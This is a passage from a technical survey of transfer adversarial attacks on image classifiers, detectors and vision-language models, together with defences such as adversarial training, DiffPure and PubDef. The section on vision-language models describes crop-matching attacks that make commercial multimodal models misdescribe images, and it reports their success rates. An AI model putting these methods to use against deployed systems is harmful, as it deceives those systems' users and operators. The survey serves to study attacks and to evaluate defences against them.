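The first step needs some queries, so this is not a pure transfer attack. But the attacker makes these queries only once, using unaltered images. The matches were also mostly intuitive and similar across target architectures, so an attacker could often guess them.

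To test the method, the researchers grouped ImageNet classes into 30 broad ones and gave 15 to the substitutes and 15 to the targets. In the first split, both sides had related classes, such as different groups of dog breeds. The second split put all the dogs on one side and all the cats and vehicles on the other, except for trains and boats. A third test went from ImageNet classifiers to classifiers of places trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. Each test compared an output attack with the multi-layer Feature Distribution Attack, using the same substitutes, ten steps and a budget of 16/255. Averaging the published results over the pairs of classes gives these targeted success rates:

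| Test | Pairs | Output attack | Feature Distribution Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 11 | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| Second split | 10 | 5.2% | 21.1% |
| Places365, class also in ImageNet | 8 | 3.1% | 43.7% |
| Places365, class not in ImageNet | 12 | 2.3% | 26.4% |

The feature attack was the stronger attack by a wide margin in every test. Its lead shrank from 25 to 16 percentage points when the classes had less in common, and from 41 to 24 points when Places365 had no matching class, but in relative terms it hardly changed. The feature attack's advantage therefore doesn't seem to grow as the target becomes less like the substitute.

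The output attack was also the weak kind from the previous section, using ten steps with cross-entropy loss and momentum but no random resizing. These tests don't show how well a longer attack with the logit loss would work when aimed at a proxy class.

The feature attack sometimes failed even when the classes matched strongly. It produced "large vehicle" 65.3% of the time with "small vehicle" as the proxy, but only 2.1% of the time with "boat", even though the target often labelled boats as large vehicles. Success also depended on the starting photograph. With "lizard" as the proxy, 84% of monkey photographs were labelled "snake", compared with 32% of clothing photographs.

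The feature attack also gave a better starting point for an attack that queries the target. Inkawhich and colleagues used "monkey" as the proxy for the weasel family and then refined the image with up to 1,000 queries. The queries raised success from 24% to 81% when they started from the feature attack's image, and from 9% to 55% when they started from the output attack's image. Queries alone reached 30%.

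### Targets that perform another task

Object detectors and segmentation models don't give one label for the whole image. A detector draws boxes around objects. The attacker could still use an ordinary classifier as the substitute and hope that images that fool it also fool the target, but the attack would then maximise a loss that doesn't correspond to anything the target computes.

Yantao Lu and colleagues proposed dispersion reduction for this situation in 2020. It chooses one middle layer of a classifier and solves

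minimise std(hₗ(x′)) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where std is the standard deviation of all the numbers in the feature map. A feature map with strong responses in some places and weak ones elsewhere helps later layers to locate an object. Flattening it removes that contrast, whatever the later layers are for.

The features (3, 1, 0.5, 2) from the earlier example have a standard deviation of 0.96. Lowering the first by 1 reduces it to 0.65, and raising the third by 1 instead reduces it to 0.74. Both changes are therefore progress under dispersion reduction, as they are under plain distance. The reverse changes would increase the standard deviation, so they would be progress only under plain distance. Dispersion reduction needs no label and doesn't take into account which features support the true class.

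Lu and colleagues reported that their attack on intermediate features damaged detection, segmentation and several commercial vision services more than existing attacks did. This supports attacking features, but a model built for a different task can still resemble the substitute. Many detectors and segmentation models start from a network first trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Such a detector may share more features with a convolutional substitute than a transformer trained on ImageNet does.

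Trained generators have also worked across these differences, including generators without feature losses. Of the generators compared earlier, researchers designed only two, CDA and BIA, with other datasets in mind. BIA averages a feature map over its channels and disrupts the result, while CDA uses a modified output loss. According to Inkawhich and colleagues, CDA's inventors used it for untargeted attacks on models that share no classes with the substitute. The attacker needs the substitute's classes to train a generator with an output loss, but the resulting perturbation can still disturb a model that lacks those classes.

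### Image encoders and vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about images in free text. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and a language model uses them to write the answer. There is no fixed list of classes, so attackers usually take a picture x_t of what they want the model to see and solve

maximise average over encoders of cos(f(x′), f(x_t)) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

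The substitutes are usually public versions of CLIP, and f is an encoder's final embedding. This embedding is also CLIP's output, although the attack looks like a feature-layer attack because it matches features and uses no class. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of captions, so an output attack aiming for "a photo of a cat" would maximise cos(f(x′), u), where u is the caption's embedding. The usual attack uses the same layer but replaces u with the embedding of a picture.

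Pictures seem to work better than captions as targets. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, credit this finding to AttackVLM, an early attack of this kind. A picture's embedding probably carries more information about how the image should look to an encoder than a short caption does. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) gives a more recent comparison on open models. Its text term alone made LLaVA give the intended answer for 27.6% of images, and adding its feature term raised this to 92.9%. But when Zhao, Li and colleagues ran the method against six commercial models, its success rate was 4% or less. The method's reference images were not public, so they had to use the target picture instead, which may have weakened the attack.

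Three related attacks have done much better on commercial models:

- M-Attack, from *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), matches a random crop of the altered image to a random crop of the target picture at each step.
- FOA-Attack, by Jia and colleagues, also matches the patch tokens. It sorts each image's tokens into a few groups and finds the cheapest way to pair the groups of one image with those of the other.
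- M-Attack-V2, by Zhao, Li and colleagues, averages gradients over several crops and adds pictures similar to the target picture. Averaging raised the similarity between successive gradients from almost zero to about 0.2.

To measure success, the researchers ask the model to describe the altered image, and a second language model scores how closely the description matches the target picture. M-Attack counts a score above 0.3 as a success and FOA-Attack requires more than 0.5, so their published rates aren't comparable. Zhao, Li and colleagues tested all three attacks at the 0.3 threshold on commercial models from late 2026, using 1,000 pairs of images and a budget of 16/255:

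| Target | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28% | 36% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26% | 33% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72% | 78% | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | 87% | 91% | 97% |

On Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was tested with only 100 pairs, the rates were 85%, 87% and 97%. Small gaps in the 100-pair tests mean little. With the same nominal settings, M-Attack-V2 reached 76% on GPT-6 Luna in one comparison and 58% in another.

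Newer models are not always harder to fool. M-Attack-V2's success rate fell from 99% of images on GPT-4o to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Different language models judged the older and newer results. Reasoning also offers little protection. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 98% of the time on o3, a reasoning model from 2025. o3 detected suspicious patterns in some images, but its final answer still matched the target picture.

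Of the attacks here, FOA-Attack comes closest to testing the effect of matching features below the final embedding. On 100 images, it fooled GPT-4o 81% of the time, compared with 76% when it matched only the final embedding and 73% for M-Attack. But FOA-Attack tries again with more groups when the first attempt fails. With one attempt, it reached 76%, so most of its lead over M-Attack came from the second attempt. If the attacker uses the target's answers to decide whether the first attempt failed, the second also relies on feedback that a pure transfer attack doesn't have.

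The choice of substitutes made a larger difference. Adding a small vision-language model and DINOv2 to the CLIP encoders raised M-Attack-V2's success on the three GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 points. The high success rates may also mean that some commercial encoders resemble CLIP. If so, the first stage of the targets could be quite close to the substitutes, even though the targets write text instead of choosing a class.

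### An unknown commercial classifier

Google Cloud Vision, which also uses its own list of labels instead of ImageNet's, allows a more direct comparison between the two kinds of attack. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the plain iterative attack changed the service's top label on 55% of images, FIA on 74%, and GAPF, a generator with a feature loss, on 94%.

Averaging their results within each group of attacks shows how the comparison changes with the target:

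| Group | DenseNet121 | Inception v3 | Google Cloud Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative attack | 79.6% | 43.6% | 55% |
| Input transformations (5 attacks) | 94.4% | 63.0% | 64% |
| Feature-layer attacks (5) | 85.5% | 67.9% | 69% |
| Generators with an output loss (2) | 90.7% | 81.5% | 83% |
| Generators with a feature loss (2) | 98.4% | 93.7% | 91% |

Feature-layer attacks trailed input transformations by 9 points on DenseNet121, the target most like the substitute. They led by 5 points on Inception v3 and the cloud service, and by 9 on a vision transformer. Two of them, TAP and an attack that copies another image's features, did worse than the plain attack on DenseNet121 but beat it by 12 points on the cloud service.

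This is the best evidence that the advantage of feature attacks grows as the target differs more from the substitute, but it has weaknesses. Some transformations fool DenseNet121 on 99% of images, which leaves almost no room for feature attacks to do better. With 100 images per attack, a 5-point lead on the cloud service is weak evidence. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, FIA does no better than momentum on a transformer, and newer output attacks beat every feature-layer attack.

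Among the generators, those with a feature loss lead by about 8 points on both DenseNet121 and the cloud service, so their advantage does not grow. Much of GAPF's 94% also comes from its being a generator, since GAP and CDA, which are generators with output losses, reached 80% and 86%. Generators tend to add much the same strong pattern to every image. For example, ImageNet classifiers labelled almost all of CDA's images "harp". Such a pattern could change the service's top label without exploiting any subtle feature that the models share.

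Changing the substitute can work as well against the service as attacking a different layer. IAA, which tunes the substitute for transfer, reached 79%, and the more robust of two adversarially trained substitutes reached 77%. Both used ordinary output attacks and did slightly better than FIA, which attacks an intermediate layer.

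## Which defences stop transferred examples, and does the attacked layer matter?

The owner of a target model can train it on adversarial examples or clean each image before classifying it. Strong adversarial training stops nearly all examples made on ordinary substitute models, whether the attack targeted the output or intermediate features. The attacked layer matters more against other defences, but so do the texture of the perturbation and the choice of substitute.

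### Adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers the loss on photographs as they are. Adversarial training lowers it on the worst allowed version of each photograph:

minimise the average of max L(f(x + δ), y) over the model's weights,

where the maximum covers every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. In practice, each training step attacks the current model with a short iterative attack, then updates the weights on the resulting images.

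This objective doesn't depend on how an attacker finds δ. If a model correctly labels every image within ε of a photograph, it also resists feature-layer attacks with that budget, because they must produce one of those images. Real models fall short of this because the attack used in training only approximates the worst perturbation. Training at one budget also doesn't guarantee resistance at a larger one.

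Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. One model that Zhao and colleagues tested was trained on 128 graphics processors, with 30 attack steps for each update. The method usually lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs as well. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) report 80.4% accuracy for an undefended ImageNet model and 63.0% for an adversarially trained one.

### Purifying the image

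A purifier g cleans the image x′ before an ordinary classifier f classifies it, so the whole system computes f(g(x′)). NRP is a purifier network trained to turn adversarial images back into the originals. Its loss combines the remaining pixel and feature differences, and its training images come from attacks that use a feature loss.

DiffPure uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove random noise. It first adds noise to the image,

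noisy image = √a · x′ + √(1 − a) · n,

where n is random noise and a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image survives. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. Ideally the added noise drowns out the perturbation, and the model fills in natural detail instead.

Smooth perturbations are harder to mask with noise. Averaging over a block of 10 × 10 pixels reduces independent noise to a tenth of its size but leaves a perturbation that is constant across the block unchanged. The denoiser can therefore preserve such a perturbation along with the image.

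### PubDef and the game over substitutes

Sitawarin and colleagues aim to stop only attackers who use public models. They describe the problem as a game in which the attacker picks a substitute model and an attack method, and the defender picks a model to maximise accuracy.

Suppose a defender has two models and an attacker has two substitutes. Each model is 90% accurate on adversarial examples from a different substitute and 50% accurate on those from the other. If the defender always uses the same model, the attacker can hold accuracy to 50%. Choosing between the models with equal probability gives an expected accuracy of 70% whichever substitute the attacker uses. With four substitutes and four matching models, the best random strategy reached 73.0%. A single model trained against all four substitutes scored between 90.4% and 96.3% on each.

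PubDef therefore trains one model to minimise

L(f(x), y) + Σᵢ πᵢ L(f(xᵢ), y),

where xᵢ is the adversarial example from the i-th combination of substitute and attack, and πᵢ is its weight. These examples don't depend on the model in training, so the defender can make them all in advance. Over 50 passes through the data, this takes about half as long as adversarial training.

The mix of substitutes matters more than their number. For CIFAR-10, the researchers used one ordinary model, two trained against different kinds of perturbation, and one trained to withstand corrupted images. Removing the model trained on corrupted images lowered accuracy under the most effective attack from 88.6% to 56.9%, while removing the ordinary model lowered it only to 83.4%.

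For ImageNet, PubDef trained on plain iterative attacks from three substitutes. The researchers tested it on examples made by running 11 attacks on each of 24 public models. It was 78.6% accurate on unaltered photographs and 63.0% accurate under the most effective attack. The adversarially trained baseline was 63.0% and 36.2% accurate, respectively.

The baseline's 36.2% probably understates how well adversarial training works. One of the 24 public models, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, appears to be the baseline itself. If so, the worst "transfer" attack on the baseline was a white-box attack. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists 34.96% accuracy for such a network under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that mostly use full access to the model. But even if every attack on the baseline had failed, its accuracy would only have matched PubDef's 63.0%.

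Only one of the 11 attacks, the Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA), targeted a feature layer. It was the weakest on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 and the strongest on CIFAR-10. Its inventors gave no rule for choosing the layer in most architectures, so the researchers applied it about a quarter of the way through each network. A poor choice of layer may explain its weak results on ImageNet.

PubDef also depends on its weights staying secret. An attacker who has them can reduce its accuracy to 0%. An attack that used 1,000 queries without access to the weights reduced its ImageNet accuracy to 32.3%, compared with 57.6% for the adversarially trained model.

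### The same attacks on four defences

Zhao and colleagues tested these defences with adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 at 16/255. Their published rates count every wrong label, including errors the defended model makes without an attack. The first row below gives those errors, and the other rows give the increase in percentage points:

| | Adversarial training | DiffPure | NRP | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
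| Errors without an attack | 22.2% | 8.3% | 9.8% | 4.6% |
| Plain iterative | −0.1 | +4.8 | +69.1 | +44.1 |
| Momentum | +0.4 | +13.1 | +39.6 | +56.2 |
| Random resizing | +0.7 | +7.8 | +71.6 | +80.9 |
| FIA (features) | +2.9 | +20.2 | +61.8 | +88.0 |
| NAA (features) | +2.6 | +20.9 | +67.0 | +84.6 |
| CDA (generator, output loss) | +3.8 | +53.7 | −5.9 | +93.5 |
| RFA (output, robust substitute) | +39.8 | +61.1 | +11.2 | +58.1 |

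Most of FIA's published 25.1% success rate against the adversarially trained model therefore comes from photographs the model mislabels even without an attack. Attacking features instead of the output adds three percentage points, compared with 40 for attacking the output of a robust substitute model.

Another adversarially trained model did far worse, mislabelling 23.0% of unaltered images, 61.2% under the plain attack and 68.2% under FIA. It was trained on perturbations of Euclidean length 3, which is only about 2/255 per pixel value when spread evenly over an image, whereas the model in the table was trained at 8/255.

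The attacked layer alone does not seem to explain which attacks remain effective against DiffPure. The total error rate under this defence was 13.1% for the plain attack and 28.5% for FIA, which targets intermediate features, but 62.0% for CDA, a generator trained with an output loss. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to texture, since DiffPure removes fine noise well but leaves smooth, large-scale patterns in place.

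NRP has the opposite weakness, removing the generators' smooth patterns but letting fine noise through. After purification, the classifier made fewer errors on CDA's images than on ordinary photographs, which suggests that NRP damages images that have no perturbation to remove. Although NRP was trained on attacks with a feature loss, FIA still raised its error rate by 62 points. The two untargeted generators with output losses produced error rates of 2.0% and 3.9%, and the two with feature losses produced 2.6% and 14.3%. All four were far less effective than the plain attack, which reached 78.9%, so the texture of a perturbation seems to matter more here than the layer where the attacker measured the loss.

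PubDef's error rate rose from 48.7% under the plain attack to 85.5% under random resizing and 92.6% under FIA, a feature-layer attack. The three attacks ranked in the same order against undefended Inception v3, so the ranking doesn't by itself show that PubDef is especially weak against feature-layer attacks. On average, the benchmark's five feature-layer attacks did no better against PubDef than its five input transformations, with error rates of 74.2% and 75.5%.

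The budget of 16/255 was also four times the 4/255 used in PubDef's own ImageNet tests. At 16/255, PubDef made more errors than undefended Inception v3 under every attack except RFA. PubDef is a ResNet-50, like the substitute, so it was probably an easier target than Inception v3.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues gives no error rates for unaltered images, so its defended results are useful mainly for comparing attacks:

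| Attack | Adversarial training | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 40.6% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| FIA (features) | 41.1% | 58.4% | 12.1% |
| BFA (features) | 44.6% | 79.7% | 26.0% |
| GRA (output) | 49.7% | 75.4% | 41.3% |
| DRA (output, fine-tuned substitute) | 70.8% | 86.4% | 75.3% |

Against the three defences, FIA does about as well as momentum, although it was slightly ahead on average against the same benchmark's undefended targets. BFA does better, but DRA, which fine-tunes the substitute before attacking it, beats both feature-layer attacks on all three defences.

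The two benchmarks also report different results for the defences. The plain attack against HGD, a denoiser trained to restore an image's features, succeeded on 84.5% of images in one benchmark and 5.9% in the other. The classifier behind the denoiser may account for some of this difference.

### Why training on one attack can leave gaps

Suppose a linear model has weights w, and every perturbation in its training points in the same direction u. Training can make w · u close to zero, so that these perturbations barely change the score. But they add no penalty for a large w · s, where s is a direction perpendicular to u. If a new attack's perturbation has a cosine of 0.2 with u and the rest of it lies along s, the component along s is 98% as long as the whole perturbation, and the model may have no protection against that component.

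White-box adversarial training is less likely to leave this gap, because once the model resists u, the training attack moves to whichever direction now raises the loss most, which may be s. PubDef's training examples are fixed in advance, so they cannot adapt this way.

Different attacks leave different patterns. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to identify which of 24 attacks had produced an image, and it was right 60.4% of the time, against about 4% by chance. It identified the broader category of attack 75.6% of the time. Attacks on features could therefore leave patterns that are missing from the training data of a defence trained on output attacks.

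Even so, PubDef worked well against attacks it had not trained on in its own tests. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 70.6% under the attacks it trained on to 63.0% under the worst of all the attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that transferable perturbations occupy only a small part of the space of possible ones. Their CIFAR-10 measurements support this better for robust substitutes than for ordinary ones. Perturbations from models with the same type of adversarial training had an average cosine similarity of about 0.23, compared with 0.04 for those from ordinary models.

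### Leading robust models

Djilani and colleagues tested stronger defences on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation limit of 4/255. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the label the target model gave before the attack, which mostly keeps the target's errors on unaltered images from being counted as successes. The substitute model was an ordinary WideResNet.

LGV, a transfer attack that collects many slightly retrained versions of the substitute, fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on close to 90% of images, but a ResNet-50 adversarially trained in 2020 on only 2.9%. Against four of the most robust models available for the study, none of the pure transfer attacks succeeded on more than 1.2% of images, although AutoAttack fooled those models on 26% to 28%.

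One defence combined a robust model with an ordinary one to keep accuracy high on unaltered photographs. It ranked second against AutoAttack but did worse than some much older defences against several transfer attacks. The researchers suspect that its ordinary model shares weaknesses with the ordinary substitute models used to craft those attacks.

None of these attacks used a feature objective. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* partly fills this gap by testing two feature-layer attacks, BFA and P2FA. The researchers made adversarial examples at 4/255 on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them on an adversarially trained one. BFA succeeded on 1.6% and P2FA on 0.6%, compared with 0.4% for the plain attack and 2.2% for OPS, the strongest output attack. Both kinds of attack almost always failed against this target when made on an ordinary substitute.

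The feature-layer attacks also did badly with full access to the robust model. The plain attack fooled it on 32.2% of images, BFA on 8.6% and P2FA on 2.0%. The settings of BFA and P2FA may suit ordinary networks better than robust ones. A defender who tested only those two attacks would greatly overestimate this model's robustness.

### Weaknesses that robust models share

An attacker can also use a robust model as the substitute. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, this raised one transfer attack's success rate against a leading robust model from 0.53% to 8.16%. *Shared Vulnerabilities* argues that defences trained for similar robustness keep similar weaknesses, so breaking one public defence can expose private ones.

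Its evidence on classifiers is modest. Among four adversarially trained models, the plain attack transferred 5.8% of the time on average and OPS 5.9%. The best plain transfer, from a robust Swin-B to a robust ViT-B, succeeded on 13.6% of images, about a third of the 42.0% that the same attack reached with full access to the ViT-B. These models share weaknesses, but each resists most transferred examples at this budget.

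The results for purifiers are more worrying. The attack, PGDTransfer, includes a purifier g in the calculation and maximises

average over k of L(f(g(x′; ωₖ)), y),

where ωₖ is the randomness in the k-th run of the purifier. It uses a fast diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, averages over five runs and passes the gradient back through the purifier to the pixels. The resulting perturbation has to survive purification to raise the loss.

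The researchers tested the images on eight other purifiers, including blurring filters, JPEG compression and DiffPure. Across these eight, the average error rate was 16.5% under an ordinary attack that ignored purification and 79.5% under PGDTransfer. (The paper's figure of 80.4% also includes the classifier without a purifier.) With DiffPure, the classifier mislabelled 4.8% of unaltered images, 6.0% of images from the ordinary attack and 63.6% of images from PGDTransfer.

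However, every purifier was paired with the same ResNet-50 classifier, and the attacker had its weights. The test shows that hiding the choice of purifier offers little protection, but it does not measure how well the attack works when the classifier is also unknown. The attack's success also depends on the attacker's purifier. When the attacker used a simple noise-and-blur filter instead of the diffusion purifier, the error rate under DiffPure was only 7.8%.

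The paper reports a similar pattern in a vision-language model when its image encoder is swapped. Attacks made on the ordinary CLIP encoder almost never transferred to three robust encoders. Attacks made on one robust encoder, FARE, fooled the model on 11.6% of images when it used another, SimCLIP, close to the 12.8% reached with full access. These encoders have the same architecture, and at least two are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so their shared origin may explain some of the transfer.

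### Training models to differ

If shared weaknesses cause transfer, a defender could train models not to share them. For small perturbations, the earlier gradient formula gives the rise in the target's loss as ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · cos θ. TRS trains an ensemble to reduce the last two factors by penalising the size of each member's gradient and the cosine between every pair of gradients. Smaller, smoother gradients also help the members stay different as an attack moves away from the original image. DVERGE, a related method, trains each member on adversarial examples made from the others and encourages different intermediate features.

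Differences between an ensemble's members provide only limited defence. If T members have perpendicular gradients of equal length, an attacker with access to all the members can follow the sum of their gradients and achieve 1/√T of the effect of attacking each one alone, or 58% with three members. An attacker without access to any member may still have a public model that resembles one of them.

Sitawarin and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10, using the most effective attack in their test on each:

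| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| TRS | 90.7% | 30.1% |
| DVERGE | 88.6% | 33.4% |
| One model trained to differ from public models | 86.1% | 49.9% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6% | 59.6% |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% |
| Adversarial training alone | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |

The third row applies TRS's penalties between the defended model and fixed public models, which addresses the threat more directly. This helps, but training on those models' adversarial examples, as PubDef does, works much better. On CIFAR-100, TRS with adversarial training beat adversarial training alone, 39.1% to 32.8%, though that baseline may again have been tested on adversarial examples made against itself.

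Computation is another obstacle, because a defender has to train and run several networks. The number of pairs that must not share weaknesses grows from three in an ensemble of three networks to 45 in one of ten. Adversarially training TRS or DVERGE ensembles on ImageNet required more computation than was available for the PubDef study.

### What a defender should test

A defender should first measure errors on unaltered images with the complete defence in place, then run every attack on those same images. The tests should include both strong output attacks and feature-layer attacks, with the attacked layer chosen separately for each substitute model. They should also use more than one perturbation budget, because the PubDef tests at 4/255 and 16/255 gave very different impressions of the defence.

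The substitutes should include an ordinary model, a robust model and a public system with the same kind of defence. A purifier should therefore be tested with attacks made through another purifier, since ordinary attacks barely affected DiffPure in the July 2026 tests. The defender should report the worst result as well as the average. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the error rate with NRP ranged from 2.0% to 93.3% depending on the attack, and both extremes came from attacks on the output.
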